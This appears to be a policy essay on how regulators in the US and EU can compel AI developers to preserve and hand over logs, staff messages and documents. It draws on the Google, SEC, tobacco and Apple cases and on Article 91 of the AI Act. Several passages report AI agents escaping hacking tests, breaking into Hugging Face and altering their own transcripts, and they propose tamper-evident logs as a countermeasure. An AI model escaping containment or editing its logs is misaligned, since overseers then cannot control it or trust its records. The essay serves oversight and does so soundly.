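Google's employees could switch the history of an internal chat on or off. With history off, the default for one-to-one chats, messages disappeared after 24 hours. In a 2023 motion, the Justice Department argued that Google should have suspended the deletion in mid-2019, when it could reasonably expect to be sued over its search business. Google instead let each employee decide which chats to save, and according to the motion few, if any, switched history on. The department said this continued for nearly four years, during which Google assured it that a legal hold "suspends auto-deletion".

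Three federal judges considered the lost chats and all criticised Google, but only one took action that could affect the outcome of a case.

Judge James Donato heard a suit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, over Google's app store. After a hearing with witnesses, he found that Google had "willfully failed to preserve" relevant chats, according to a later order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). He told the jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, but nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed, because the jurors also saw a great deal of other evidence.

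In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised web search. He was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail, as quoted in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. He imposed no sanction, although Reuters' *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) described the decision as a warning to other companies. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found Google liable for monopolising parts of the online advertising market. She wrote of its "systemic disregard" for the rules on lost evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. She also declined to impose sanctions "at this juncture", but added that this did not mean she condoned the loss of evidence, according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest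 Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025).

The kind of trial explains the difference more than how seriously the judges took the deletion. Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases without a jury and found enough surviving evidence to rule against Google, so an inference from the missing chats would not have changed the outcome. Advertisers and publishers suing Google in New York made this point in May 2025, when they asked another judge for permission to seek such an inference. Google replied that the plaintiffs had not shown it hid evidence, given the "mountains" of electronic information it had provided (Sawicki, 2025, *Google Fights MDL Plaintiffs' Sanctions Bid Over Lost Chats*).

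These rulings give companies little incentive to preserve records. If enough evidence survives to prove the case, the company may face little penalty for the deletion. If the deletion removed the only proof, the other side must persuade a court to make up for the missing evidence, which is difficult. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. Without that finding, the judge can do no more than is necessary to repair the harm.

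An adverse inference is also of limited use to a safety regulator. A jury choosing between Epic and Google can hold a missing message against Google, but a regulator investigating how a model escaped from a test needs to know what the message said.

### The 2024 change in wording

On 26 January 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division announced new standard wording that refers specifically to collaboration tools and ephemeral messaging (services that let messages disappear). According to the Justice Department, the agencies added it to their letters telling companies to preserve records, their requests for documents about mergers, and their compulsory demands, including grand jury subpoenas.

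The FTC and DOJ clarified companies' preservation obligations because they were concerned that companies were not preserving or producing some kinds of documents, according to Covington's *Antitrust Agencies Clarify Their Position on Companies Preservation Obligations* (2024). Miller Canfield's *FTC DOJ Emphasize Duty to Preserve Ephemeral Messaging Collaboration Platforms* explains that the agencies now also ask which messaging applications a company uses and how long it keeps the data, and that they have warned that failures to comply could lead to obstruction of justice charges.

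The agencies said that the duty was not new. Manish Kumar of the Justice Department's antitrust division said the change would mean that companies and their lawyers could not "feign ignorance". That should help prove intent, because a company that has received a letter naming Slack and Signal cannot easily claim that it forgot about them. But the new wording does not help recover messages that disappeared before the letter arrived. An AI regulator could copy the wording and add agent logs, prompts to internal models and saved checkpoints to the list.

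### Penalties for unrecorded messages at financial firms

American brokers have a stricter duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator, requires them to keep messages about their business for at least three years, whether or not anyone is investigating. For years, many of their staff got around the rule by using WhatsApp or texting from personal phones.

In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage admitted that it had failed to keep such messages and paid the SEC $125 million. The SEC said that supervisors responsible for enforcing the rule had broken it themselves, and that the missing messages had affected its other investigations. In September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay a total of more than $1.1 billion. By late 2024, the SEC said it had imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms since the JPMorgan case, and in January 2025 it announced another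 $63 million in penalties against 12 more firms. The US futures regulator had separately imposed more than $1 billion in penalties.

The SEC had to show only that the messages were about business and that the firm had not kept them. It did not have to show that a lost message contained anything important, or that anyone had meant to hide it. This makes the duty much easier to enforce than the one in the Google cases, but it also means that firms can pay large sums when no customer has been harmed. Two of the SEC's commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected in 2024 that no firm could comply perfectly and urged the agency to rethink its approach.

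They had a point, because no company can control every text its employees send. But the number of firms suggests that the decades-old rule had little effect on texting until the SEC started to check. An AI law could apply the duty to staff who train, evaluate, secure or release the most capable models, and require them to discuss that work on systems the company records. The company would be responsible for its own systems and for taking reasonable steps to enforce the rule, but a stray text from a personal phone would not by itself be a breach.

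### Would companies test less and write less?

Developers might respond to such powers by running fewer tests and keeping fewer notes, so that they have fewer failures to hand over. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could draw unwelcome scrutiny by disclosing that its models work with little human oversight. They reply that finding problems early is in the company's own interest. That is true when a problem would cause an expensive accident, but less clear when it would mainly delay a release.

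In other industries, legal concerns appear to have led companies to keep fewer records and even stop research. After GM's ignition-switch recall, Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. In 2008, Google executives made disappearing chats the default and told staff to write carefully, citing the legal and regulatory matters the company faced. In 1984, Philip Morris closed a laboratory where Victor DeNoble had shown that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. DeNoble later testified that managers had worried about the effect of his work on lawsuits.

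In each of these cases people feared lawsuits at least as much as regulators, so the examples don't isolate the effect of a regulator's demand. The Federal Reserve provides a cleaner test. Members of its interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings existed, and the Fed decided to publish them after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found signs of conformity, but they found that less experienced members came better prepared and used more data, and judged the overall effect to be positive. Publication is more threatening than a confidential demand, so the effect on staff at an AI company might be smaller.

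If companies cut back on any tests, they will probably cut back on those that look for signs that a model deceives its overseers. Such tests have less commercial value than tests of coding ability and may produce only bad news. Developers need coding tests to improve and sell their models, and the same tests show a good deal about hacking.

The law can require developers to run those tests. Drug makers cannot avoid bad results by skipping trials, because they need the trials to get approval. A developer could still run a required test half-heartedly, so the rule would have to specify a minimum number of attempts and amount of computing power. Regulators would have to update those minimums as models changed. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report scores on certain tests after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A fixed schedule would also make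 a missing test easy to notice.

Requiring developers to fill in a set form can reduce the incentive to write less down. A release form could require the results, the known weaknesses, the names of those who approved the release and any objections. Even a lawyer who advises engineers to take no notes can't advise the company to leave a compulsory form blank. But forms encourage stock phrases, and staff may treat filling them in as a chore, so they work best for facts such as scores and dates.

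Candid accounts of mistakes need protection as well. In 2001 Denmark began requiring air traffic controllers to report their errors, and protected those who did from punishment and publicity. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. In the United States, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and the system has received more than two million reports. The Danish figures are good evidence that fear had kept people silent, but because reporting became compulsory at the same time, they can't show how much of the rise was due to the protection. They also don't measure how much safer flying became.

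An AI law could similarly bar employers and the regulator from punishing an engineer who promptly reports a mistake, and keep the report out of private lawsuits. These protections should not cover the underlying facts. Under American patient safety law, hospitals can keep certain analyses of their errors confidential, but a patient's original medical record stays available. If an AI company could protect a log by attaching it to a safety report, the regulator would lose more information than it gained.

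Protecting the company is harder to justify, because it may profit from releasing a model it knows to be dangerous, while a controller who admits an error had little to gain from making it. The regulator could reduce the penalty for a company that finds, reports and fixes a problem, and increase it for one that hides what it finds.

### Logs that agents cannot alter

Agents under investigation may also have altered their own logs, as Charnock and colleagues report of some of the OpenAI transcripts. An agent should therefore never be the only source for its log. A separate computer that the agents cannot reach can record each command and outside connection as it happens.

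Each log entry should be stored immediately on a computer separate from the one the agent is using. Transcripts at OpenAI were missing some of the agents' activity because the agents' temporary computers had reset or their runs had ended early. A log kept elsewhere would probably have survived.

The company must also be able to prove that nobody, including its own staff, changed the log afterwards. It can compute a hash for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later alters entry 500, its hash will no longer match the one used to compute entry 501's hash. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every hash from there to the end. The company can make this detectable by sending the latest hash to the regulator, or another outsider, every hour. The recipient cannot read the log's contents from the hash, but if an inspector later recomputes the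 chain and gets a different result, someone has changed the log.

The SEC already has a comparable rule for brokers. It long required them to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, it has also accepted systems that track every change and can restore the original.

These methods protect an entry only from the moment it is recorded. If the recording computer missed an action or received false information, the chain of hashes will preserve the mistake. Inspectors should therefore compare the log with records that the agents could not have altered, such as a cloud provider's bills for computing time, network records from the company's internet provider and, after an attack, the victim's logs.

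## Writing a demand that a court will enforce

A company that doesn't want to hand over logs or staff messages can argue that the regulator's demand is unlawful. In the United States, a court usually hears this argument before any punishment, because most agencies have to ask a court to enforce a demand. The European Commission can fine a company without going to court, so the company has to ask a court to annul the demand or the fine. Judges in both systems check whether the regulator has authority over the subject, has explained what it is investigating, and is asking for relevant material, though EU judges check the explanation more strictly.

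### The American test

The American test comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a federal labour official demanded records from newspaper publishers to check whether they were obeying wage and hour law. The publishers argued that the official first had to show that the law covered them. The court disagreed, because finding that out was one purpose of the investigation. The court required only that Congress had authorised the investigation, that the records were relevant to it, and that the demand was no broader than the investigation needed.

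In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had told salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier order against them. The court held that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to make sure that it isn't. Courts still use the three conditions it set for enforcing a demand:

- the inquiry is within the agency's authority
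- the demand is not too indefinite
- the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry

A company can also object that a demand is too burdensome, but it must prove it. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington held that companies must expect some burden, and that a demand goes too far only if it threatens to seriously disrupt the business. A large AI developer would have trouble showing that.

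Kwon and Casper worry that a regulator cannot compel the facts that would show that the law covers an internal model. *Oklahoma Press* partly resolves this problem, because it allows an American agency to demand those facts while coverage is still in doubt, provided that the agency's statute lets it investigate possible violations by anyone. The Senate bill that would require only "covered" developers to hand over weights and code does not clearly grant that authority. Its drafters could fix this by letting the regulator ask any company how much computing power it has used and what its models can do.

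American courts seldom refuse to enforce a demand, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that polices lenders, lost one case because it described the purpose of its investigation badly. In 2015 it sent a demand to the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools. The law required the bureau to state the conduct under investigation and the legal provision that applied to it. The bureau wrote that it was investigating "unlawful acts and practices in connection with accrediting for-profit colleges".

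In April 2017, in *CFPB v. ACICS*, the appeals court in Washington refused to enforce the demand because its stated purpose was too vague. Judges compare documents with that purpose to decide whether they are relevant. The bureau had not identified the acts that might be unlawful or explained how accreditation was connected to the consumer finance laws it enforces. A regulator that wrote to a developer about "unlawful practices in connection with AI safety" would make the same mistake. It would do better to write that it was investigating whether the company had misled customers about how it monitors its agents.

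The ruling rested on the wording of the bureau's statute, so it does not bind every agency, but the FTC's statute has almost the same wording for civil investigative demands. The court left open whether the bureau could investigate accreditation at all. The bureau was free to try again with a better explanation, but it had already spent twenty months on a demand that produced nothing.

### Necessity and reasons in the EU

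The closest European precedents come from competition law, where the Commission has demanded company documents for decades. In 2011 it ordered several cement makers to answer a very long questionnaire about their transactions in 12 member states over ten years. It said it suspected restrictions on imports, market sharing, price coordination and "related anticompetitive practices" in cement and related markets.

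HeidelbergCement, a German producer, sued. In March 2016 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the decision because the Commission had not explained clearly enough what it suspected. Both the company and a court need to know this to judge whether the questions are necessary. The Commission had raided cement companies more than two years before it sent the questionnaire, so it could have been more precise. The court might have accepted a vaguer explanation at the start of the investigation. By the time the court ruled, the Commission had already closed the case for lack of evidence.

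Meta sued over the amount and kind of material the Commission demanded. In May 2020 the Commission, which was investigating how Facebook used data and ran its classified-ads service, ordered Meta to produce every document written or received by three of its managers that contained certain search terms. The terms included everyday phrases such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023). The Commission threatened to fine Meta €8 million for each day it failed to comply. Meta objected that most of the matching documents would be irrelevant, and that some contained private information, such as employees' medical details.

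The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed Meta's case in May 2023. Alessi (2026) explains that a request is necessary if the Commission "could reasonably suppose", at the time, that the information may help it establish whether an infringement took place. This test allows requests that capture a good deal of irrelevant material, because nobody can know in advance what a search will find. The judges also declined to assess the search terms as a whole. Meta had to show what was wrong with particular terms, and it did not do so for enough of them to defeat the request.

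The Commission's concessions made the demand easier to defend. It cut the number of custodians (the people whose files a company must search) from 58 to three and amended the search terms. After a judge intervened in October 2020, it also agreed to a virtual data room for documents with sensitive personal information. A few Commission officials could read them while Meta's lawyers watched and commented, and only the relevant documents went into the case file. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023) held that Meta had failed to show that this arrangement gave too little protection.

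Meta appealed, arguing that the search terms were bound to capture mostly irrelevant documents and that the Commission should have offered safeguards like those it applies when it inspects a company's offices, according to a notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. In an inspection, lawyers can argue with officials over each document before anyone copies it, but when a company runs the search itself, the Commission receives everything that matches. In February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing the appeal. His opinion is not binding, but judges usually follow such opinions (Foo, 2026, *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands*). No final judgment had been publicly reported by early December.

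In the cement case, the court might have upheld even a very long questionnaire if the Commission had stated its suspicion precisely. In Meta's case, the court accepted very broad search terms partly because the Commission had reduced the number of people covered and protected private material. An AI regulator that wants staff messages could state its suspicion precisely, limit the number of people covered, and protect private material from the beginning.

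### What Article 91 allows

The first paragraph of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation that the AI Act already requires the provider to write, such as the technical description of a model. The Commission can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider is complying. As the sentence is worded, only the additional information has to be necessary. The AI Office can therefore obtain the compulsory documents by asking for them, but it should be ready to explain why it needs agent logs or an engineer's messages.

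The second paragraph allows, but does not require, a "structured dialogue" before the request. The third lets the Act's scientific panel ask the Commission to request information. The panel must give reasons, and its access to the information must be necessary for its work and proportionate.

The fourth paragraph lists what a request must contain: its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. It sets no minimum or maximum length for the deadline. The Commission does not have to suspect a violation, because checking compliance is a sufficient purpose. This makes the power closer to the one in *Morton Salt* than to the one in the cement case. But EU institutions must give reasons for their binding acts, so a provider could still complain that a request was too vague.

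Under the fifth paragraph, a provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains "fully responsible" if they get something wrong. The provider therefore cannot avoid a fine by blaming the law firm that ran the search.

Competition law gives the Commission two ways to ask for information, a simple request and a binding decision. Article 91 combines features of both.

| | Simple request in competition law | Binding decision in competition law | Request under Article 91 |
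|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive it | Any company that may have useful information | The same | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Whether the recipient must answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the Commission can fine | Incorrect or misleading answers | Those, and incomplete, late or missing answers | Incorrect, incomplete, misleading or missing answers |
| Daily penalties until the company answers | No | Yes | No |
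| Whether the recipient can challenge it in court directly | Generally not | Yes | Not yet tested |

The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In a competition case, a company that received a request with that title could decline to answer without being fined. An AI developer would be unwise to assume the same, because under Article 91 the provider "shall supply the information requested". The AI Office could prevent confusion by dropping the word "simple".

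Article 91 applies only to providers, so the AI Office cannot use it to question the company that rents computers to a developer, an outside evaluator such as METR, or a victim such as Hugging Face. The Office can ask them to help voluntarily. In a competition case, the Commission can question customers and rivals and compare their answers with the suspect's.

Article 91 also does not allow officials to enter a developer's premises. The recital on the AI Office's powers, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), mentions requests for information, evaluations of models and requests for corrective measures, but not inspections. However, when the same company makes both a model and the product built on it, the Act also gives the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over the product, including unannounced visits. These powers might let officials inspect a company that sells a chatbot built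 on its own model, but they would be a weak basis for inspecting a laboratory where staff test an unreleased model.

### The AI Office's first requests

In March, before the AI Office could compel answers, an official said that larger providers were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The European Commission calls informal talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when those talks are not enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

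The office sent its first requests on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking among other things how they train their models, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler. With so many recipients, this looks more like a survey of the industry than a response to companies that had refused to talk. In May, Christoph had suggested starting this way because it would make requests routine and expose gaps early. Standard questions also make it harder for a company to argue that the office has singled it out.

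The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents became public in October. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told the scientific panel that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission sent the two companies more questions. According to Uuk, these included where in the EU the incidents had effects and what the companies knew about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

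Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not police the testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

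Each side can find support in the text of the Act. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Scannell could answer that this duty begins only once the model is on the market.

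The Commission may not need to win this argument to request information. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU, so they already have duties under the Act. The people and systems that failed to contain one model may also protect the models on sale, so the Commission could reasonably think that questions about the failure would help it judge whether those models are secure. Questions about an unreleased model alone would be harder to defend. The Commission's question about effects in the EU therefore matters beyond measuring the damage, because its theory of why the Act applies depends on the answer.

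A court may never rule on the dispute unless the Commission fines one of the companies or demands something that they refuse to provide.

### American demands to OpenAI

The FTC has been sending demands to OpenAI since 2023. In its first known civil investigative demand, the agency made 49 inquiries and requested 17 classes of documents, according to Mintz (2023). It asked, among other things, what data OpenAI had used to train each language model since mid-2020, how the company had obtained the data, and how it had vetted the sources, according to CIO Dive. The FTC said it was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in "unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" or in deceptive practices that risked harm to consumers, including reputational harm, as quoted in Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023).

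This purpose is more specific than the one that failed in *ACICS*, because it identifies the kinds of conduct and harm that concern the FTC. A company can see why questions about false statements by ChatGPT belong in such an investigation. The part about risks to consumers is broader and could cover almost any fault in a chatbot. In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic new demands for documents on safety incidents, according to a Bot Mutiny report that cited Axios.

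The FTC can also collect information without alleging a violation. In January 2024 it used its power to study an industry, known as section 6(b), to order OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to report on their investments and partnerships. Such orders suit questions such as how developers test their agents, where a regulator wants to understand common practice before it accuses anyone.

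On 12 June 2026, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 state attorneys general, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. A joint subpoena spares a company from answering 42 different ones, which weakens any complaint about the burden.

After the Hugging Face breach, state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter on 4 August to preserve all potentially relevant material. The letter made an investigation foreseeable, which is enough to start a duty to preserve that material even without a subpoena.

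The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) followed on 20 August, making 16 requests and giving OpenAI 25 days to answer. Parts of it are well drafted. It defines the incident by reference to OpenAI's own announcement and Hugging Face's technical timeline, as each stood on a given date, so the company cannot claim to be unsure which events are covered. It requests only documents "sufficient to ascertain" the losses, so OpenAI need not collect every email that mentions the damage.

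Other parts invite objections. Under the definitions, "and" and "or" are to make the requests "as broad as possible". The seventh request is for all materials relating to the unreleased model. Read literally, that covers its weights, training data and source code. The subpoena does not mention any of these by name or offer them special protection. The eighth is for the identity of every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. It has no date limit, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed out. It is hard to see how an engineer's complaint about an unrelated test years ago would help explain the breach. The request could also discourage employees from speaking up, because a state government would learn who they were. Alabama could have asked first for the concerns without names, and then for the names of a few people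 it needed to interview.

The subpoena is also unclear about its purpose. It cites the state's consumer protection statute and refers to a deceptive trade practices investigation, but does not identify the deception. Four days later, a press release from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) explained that the state wanted to know whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products had broken consumer protection law. State courts apply their own rules, so *ACICS* would not necessarily have made the subpoena invalid. Still, the subpoena should have included the press release's explanation, which would have added only one sentence.

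Alabama's format instructions suit an office dispute better than an attack by AI agents. The state wanted most documents as separate 8.5-by-11-inch page images unless its staff agreed to another format. At a million tokens each, the 1,300 or so transcripts that the METR and Redwood researchers received would fill about 1.7 million pages, which would be much harder to search than the original text. The instructions also contradict each other, because they allow a company to redact privileged passages but forbid it to mask any part of a document, so OpenAI could fairly have asked which rule to follow.

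Florida's criminal subpoena is much narrower. State prosecutors were investigating ChatGPT's conversations with a man accused of a shooting at Florida State University in 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists what they requested for the period from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026: policies and training materials about users who threaten to harm others or themselves, policies on reporting crimes to the police, and the dates of any changes. They also requested organisation charts for three dates.

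OpenAI would find it difficult to call these requests indefinite. They can reveal only so much, since a policy does not show whether staff followed it. But prosecutors would learn from the charts who was responsible for the policy on the day of the shooting, and could request those people's messages in a second subpoena. Alabama asked for everything at once, which may produce evidence sooner if the company cooperates, but gives the company's lawyers much more to negotiate about if it doesn't.

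### Rewriting "all documents concerning safety"

Suppose that on 9 March an AI agent escapes from a developer's hacking test and breaks into a hospital's network. The developer notices on 20 March and tells the regulator. An official drafts a demand for "all documents concerning safety".

The developer will reasonably object that "safety" could cover the hacking test, advice to suicidal users and the office fire drill, and that the draft has no dates. If the company has 5,000 employees who each write 40 messages a working day, covering the last three years would mean searching about 150 million messages. An American judge might well narrow such a demand instead of rejecting it, but the regulator would lose months. An EU court could annul it for failing to make clear what the regulator wanted to know.

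A better draft could use the wording below.

| Part of the demand | Revised wording | American test | EU test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To establish whether the company adequately contained and monitored its agents during hacking tests, as the named section of the law requires | Authority, and a clear statement of the conduct and the law | A stated legal basis and purpose |
| Systems | The escaped model, other versions from the same training run, the test environment and the software that monitored it | Definiteness | A specific description of the information |
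| Dates | 1 February to 30 April | Relevance | Necessity |
| Custodians | The engineer who built the test environment, the security engineer on duty, the manager of the tests, the head of safety and the executive who approved the tests | Burden | Necessity |
| Records | All transcripts and network logs from 9 to 20 March, 200 random transcripts from the other dates, test results and approvals, and message threads that mention the test, the model or the hospital | Relevance | Necessity, for each search term |
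| Format | Logs as searchable text with their original times, spreadsheets as spreadsheets, and sensitive private messages in a data room | Burden | Proportionate protection of private information |
| Deadlines | Five stages over 45 days | Burden | A stated and realistic period |

The purpose is the most important part of the demand because judges measure the rest against it. With this purpose, the regulator can explain why it wants the approval of the test but not the company's research on suicidal users. The regulator should also cite the legal duty the company may have broken, and check that this duty exists before the demand reaches a judge.

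A demand needs to describe the systems it covers in a way that doesn't depend on their names, because developers use code names. A demand for records about "Model 7" might miss records that refer to the same model by its code name. The phrase "other versions from the same training run" avoids this without extending the demand to every model the company has made.

The date range begins about five weeks before the escape, to cover the design and approval of the test, and ends about six weeks after the company noticed, to cover its response. With five custodians instead of 5,000, the company has to search around 13,000 messages that they wrote, plus those they received. If the regulator doesn't yet know who the custodians are, it can describe their jobs and have the company name them in the first week.

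Staged deadlines let the regulator use the early answers to improve the later requests:

- By day 2, the company confirms that it has switched off automatic deletion for these systems and people.
- By day 7, it lists the tests, the model's other names, the custodians and the places where it stores the records. It also reports how many messages each search term finds.
- By day 14, it produces the transcripts and network logs from the escape, and any incident reports.
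- By day 30, it produces the sample of other transcripts, the test results and settings, and the documents that approved the tests.
- By day 45, it produces the messages, with a list of any that it withholds as privileged.

The counts due on day 7 take the company little effort to produce and are useful to both sides. If the word "hospital" matches 9,000 messages because the developer also sells software to hospitals, the regulator can replace it with the name of the hospital that the agent attacked. In the EU, where a court may examine each term separately, the regulator would also have a record of why it kept the other terms. An AI company may offer to have a model sort the messages instead of using search terms. This could find relevant threads that contain none of the terms, but the regulator should ask for the instructions given to the model and a random sample of the messages it rejected.

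The company hands over logs before messages because logs are less intrusive and may show that the regulator chose the wrong people's messages to search. If the logs show that the agent got out through a system run by another team, the regulator can replace a custodian before the company has searched that person's messages. Under Article 91, it would be safer to make such a change in a new request with its own deadline, so that nobody can dispute what the company had to provide.

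A narrow demand can miss important evidence. The revised version would not cover a similar escape in December, or a warning from an engineer who is not among the five. Alabama's drafters may have written so broadly to avoid missing such evidence. The period OpenAI set for the METR and Redwood investigation had the same weakness, because it left out the related events in May.

The regulator can cover much of this gap with questions instead of a larger search. It could ask the company to list every earlier time an agent left a test environment, and to state when managers first heard that this test might be unsafe. The company can answer without searching 5,000 people's messages, so the questions can go further back in time than the demand for documents. If the company reports an escape in December, the regulator has a specific reason to ask for that month's logs.

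## Claims of privilege, trade secrecy and free speech

Even after a regulator narrows its demand to five people's messages, the company may refuse to hand over some of them. It can withhold a document as confidential legal advice, ask the regulator to protect it as a trade secret, or argue that the demand violates its freedom of speech. Each of these claims protects a legitimate interest, but companies have used them to hide evidence. Some officials have also sent demands to punish their critics.

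### Privilege

Privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers. It lets people tell their lawyers the truth. An engineer who suspects that a test broke the law can ask for advice without creating evidence for a prosecutor, and the company may then stop the test sooner. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the company can withhold the engineer's email but must still say when the test ran and what happened.

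Tobacco companies also tried to shield facts with legal privilege. In 1979 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, proposed sending scientific reports from its parent company through the legal department, which would strengthen a claim of privilege while still letting the company's scientists read them. At the industry's Council for Tobacco Research, lawyers chose some projects for their usefulness in court. Judge Gladys Kessler, who ruled against the industry in a federal racketeering case in 2006, found that lawyers had told scientists what to study and what not to study.

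Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield sued the tobacco industry in 1994, and the companies claimed privilege over more than 200,000 documents. The judge had them sort the documents into categories. A special master, a lawyer appointed by the court, examined samples and recommended releasing whole categories. Some of the documents had never been privileged, and others lost protection because privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud. The companies objected that they were entitled to a ruling on each document. About 39,000 documents were released in April 1998, after the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. The trial had begun in January, and the case settled in May for more than $6 billion.

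Ruling by category may have exposed a few letters that deserved protection. But ruling on each document separately would have taken longer than the trial, and the companies had made the documents harder to sort by mixing research with legal advice.

Apple also claimed privilege far too broadly. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered it to let app developers direct customers to payment options outside its App Store. Apple later allowed this but charged a 27 percent commission on those purchases. Epic Games complained, and in May 2024 the court ordered Apple to produce internal documents about its compliance. Apple produced 95,000 and withheld 57,000, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

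That December, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson overruled several of Apple's privilege claims (MLex, *Apple's privilege claims over documents in Epic Games' dispute overruled*, 2024). *Apple To Appeal Epic's Atty-Client Privilege Challenge Win* (Atkins, 2024) described an agreement to re-review all 57,000 documents with a special master's help. Apple eventually withdrew 42 percent of its claims, according to Best Law Firms' *General Counsel Warn Apple Ruling Threatens Attorney-Client Privilege*. If that share applied to all the withheld documents, Epic had been waiting for about 24,000 that Apple could not justify withholding.

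Perkins Coie's *Apple Faces Severe Penalties in Epic v. Apple Case* explains that the newly produced documents shed light on Apple's decisions and what it had told the court. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held the company in contempt and found that there had been false testimony under oath. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld much of her order that December in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025), but reversed a permanent ban on commissions.

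Two trade groups supported Apple on privilege, according to 9to5Mac's *Tech groups back Apple in fight over attorney–client privilege limits*. Corporate lawyers worry that staff will stop consulting them if courts treat emails that mix business and legal matters as ordinary business records. Such emails are hard to classify, but Apple withdrew more than two-fifths of its privilege claims after a second review, which suggests that many of them were not difficult cases.

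Courts often lack the time to review withheld documents even once. In *Affinity Credit Union v. Apple*, another suit against the company, the judge faced challenges to tens of thousands of entries on a privilege log (the list of what a company has withheld and why) and wrote that the court did not have the resources to resolve them.

A random sample makes the task manageable. At one minute per document, reading 57,000 would take 950 hours, while reading 300 would take five. If 126 of the 300 were not privileged, the reviewer could estimate that about 42 percent of all the claims were unjustified, give or take six points. If the estimate exceeded a statutory limit of, say, 10 percent, the company could be required to review everything again within a month and pay for an outsider to check the result. The reviewer should be independent of the regulator's investigators, so that the investigators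 do not see privileged advice.

### European lawyers and American bank examiners

In EU competition cases, advice from a company's own lawyers is not privileged. In 2003 the Commission inspected an English chemicals business owned by the Dutch company Akzo Nobel and copied emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer. The Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that the emails were not privileged, because a lawyer who depends on the company for a salary is less independent than an outside lawyer, even if both belong to the same bar. Correspondence with outside lawyers is privileged if it concerns the company's defence and the lawyers are entitled to practise in the European Economic Area.

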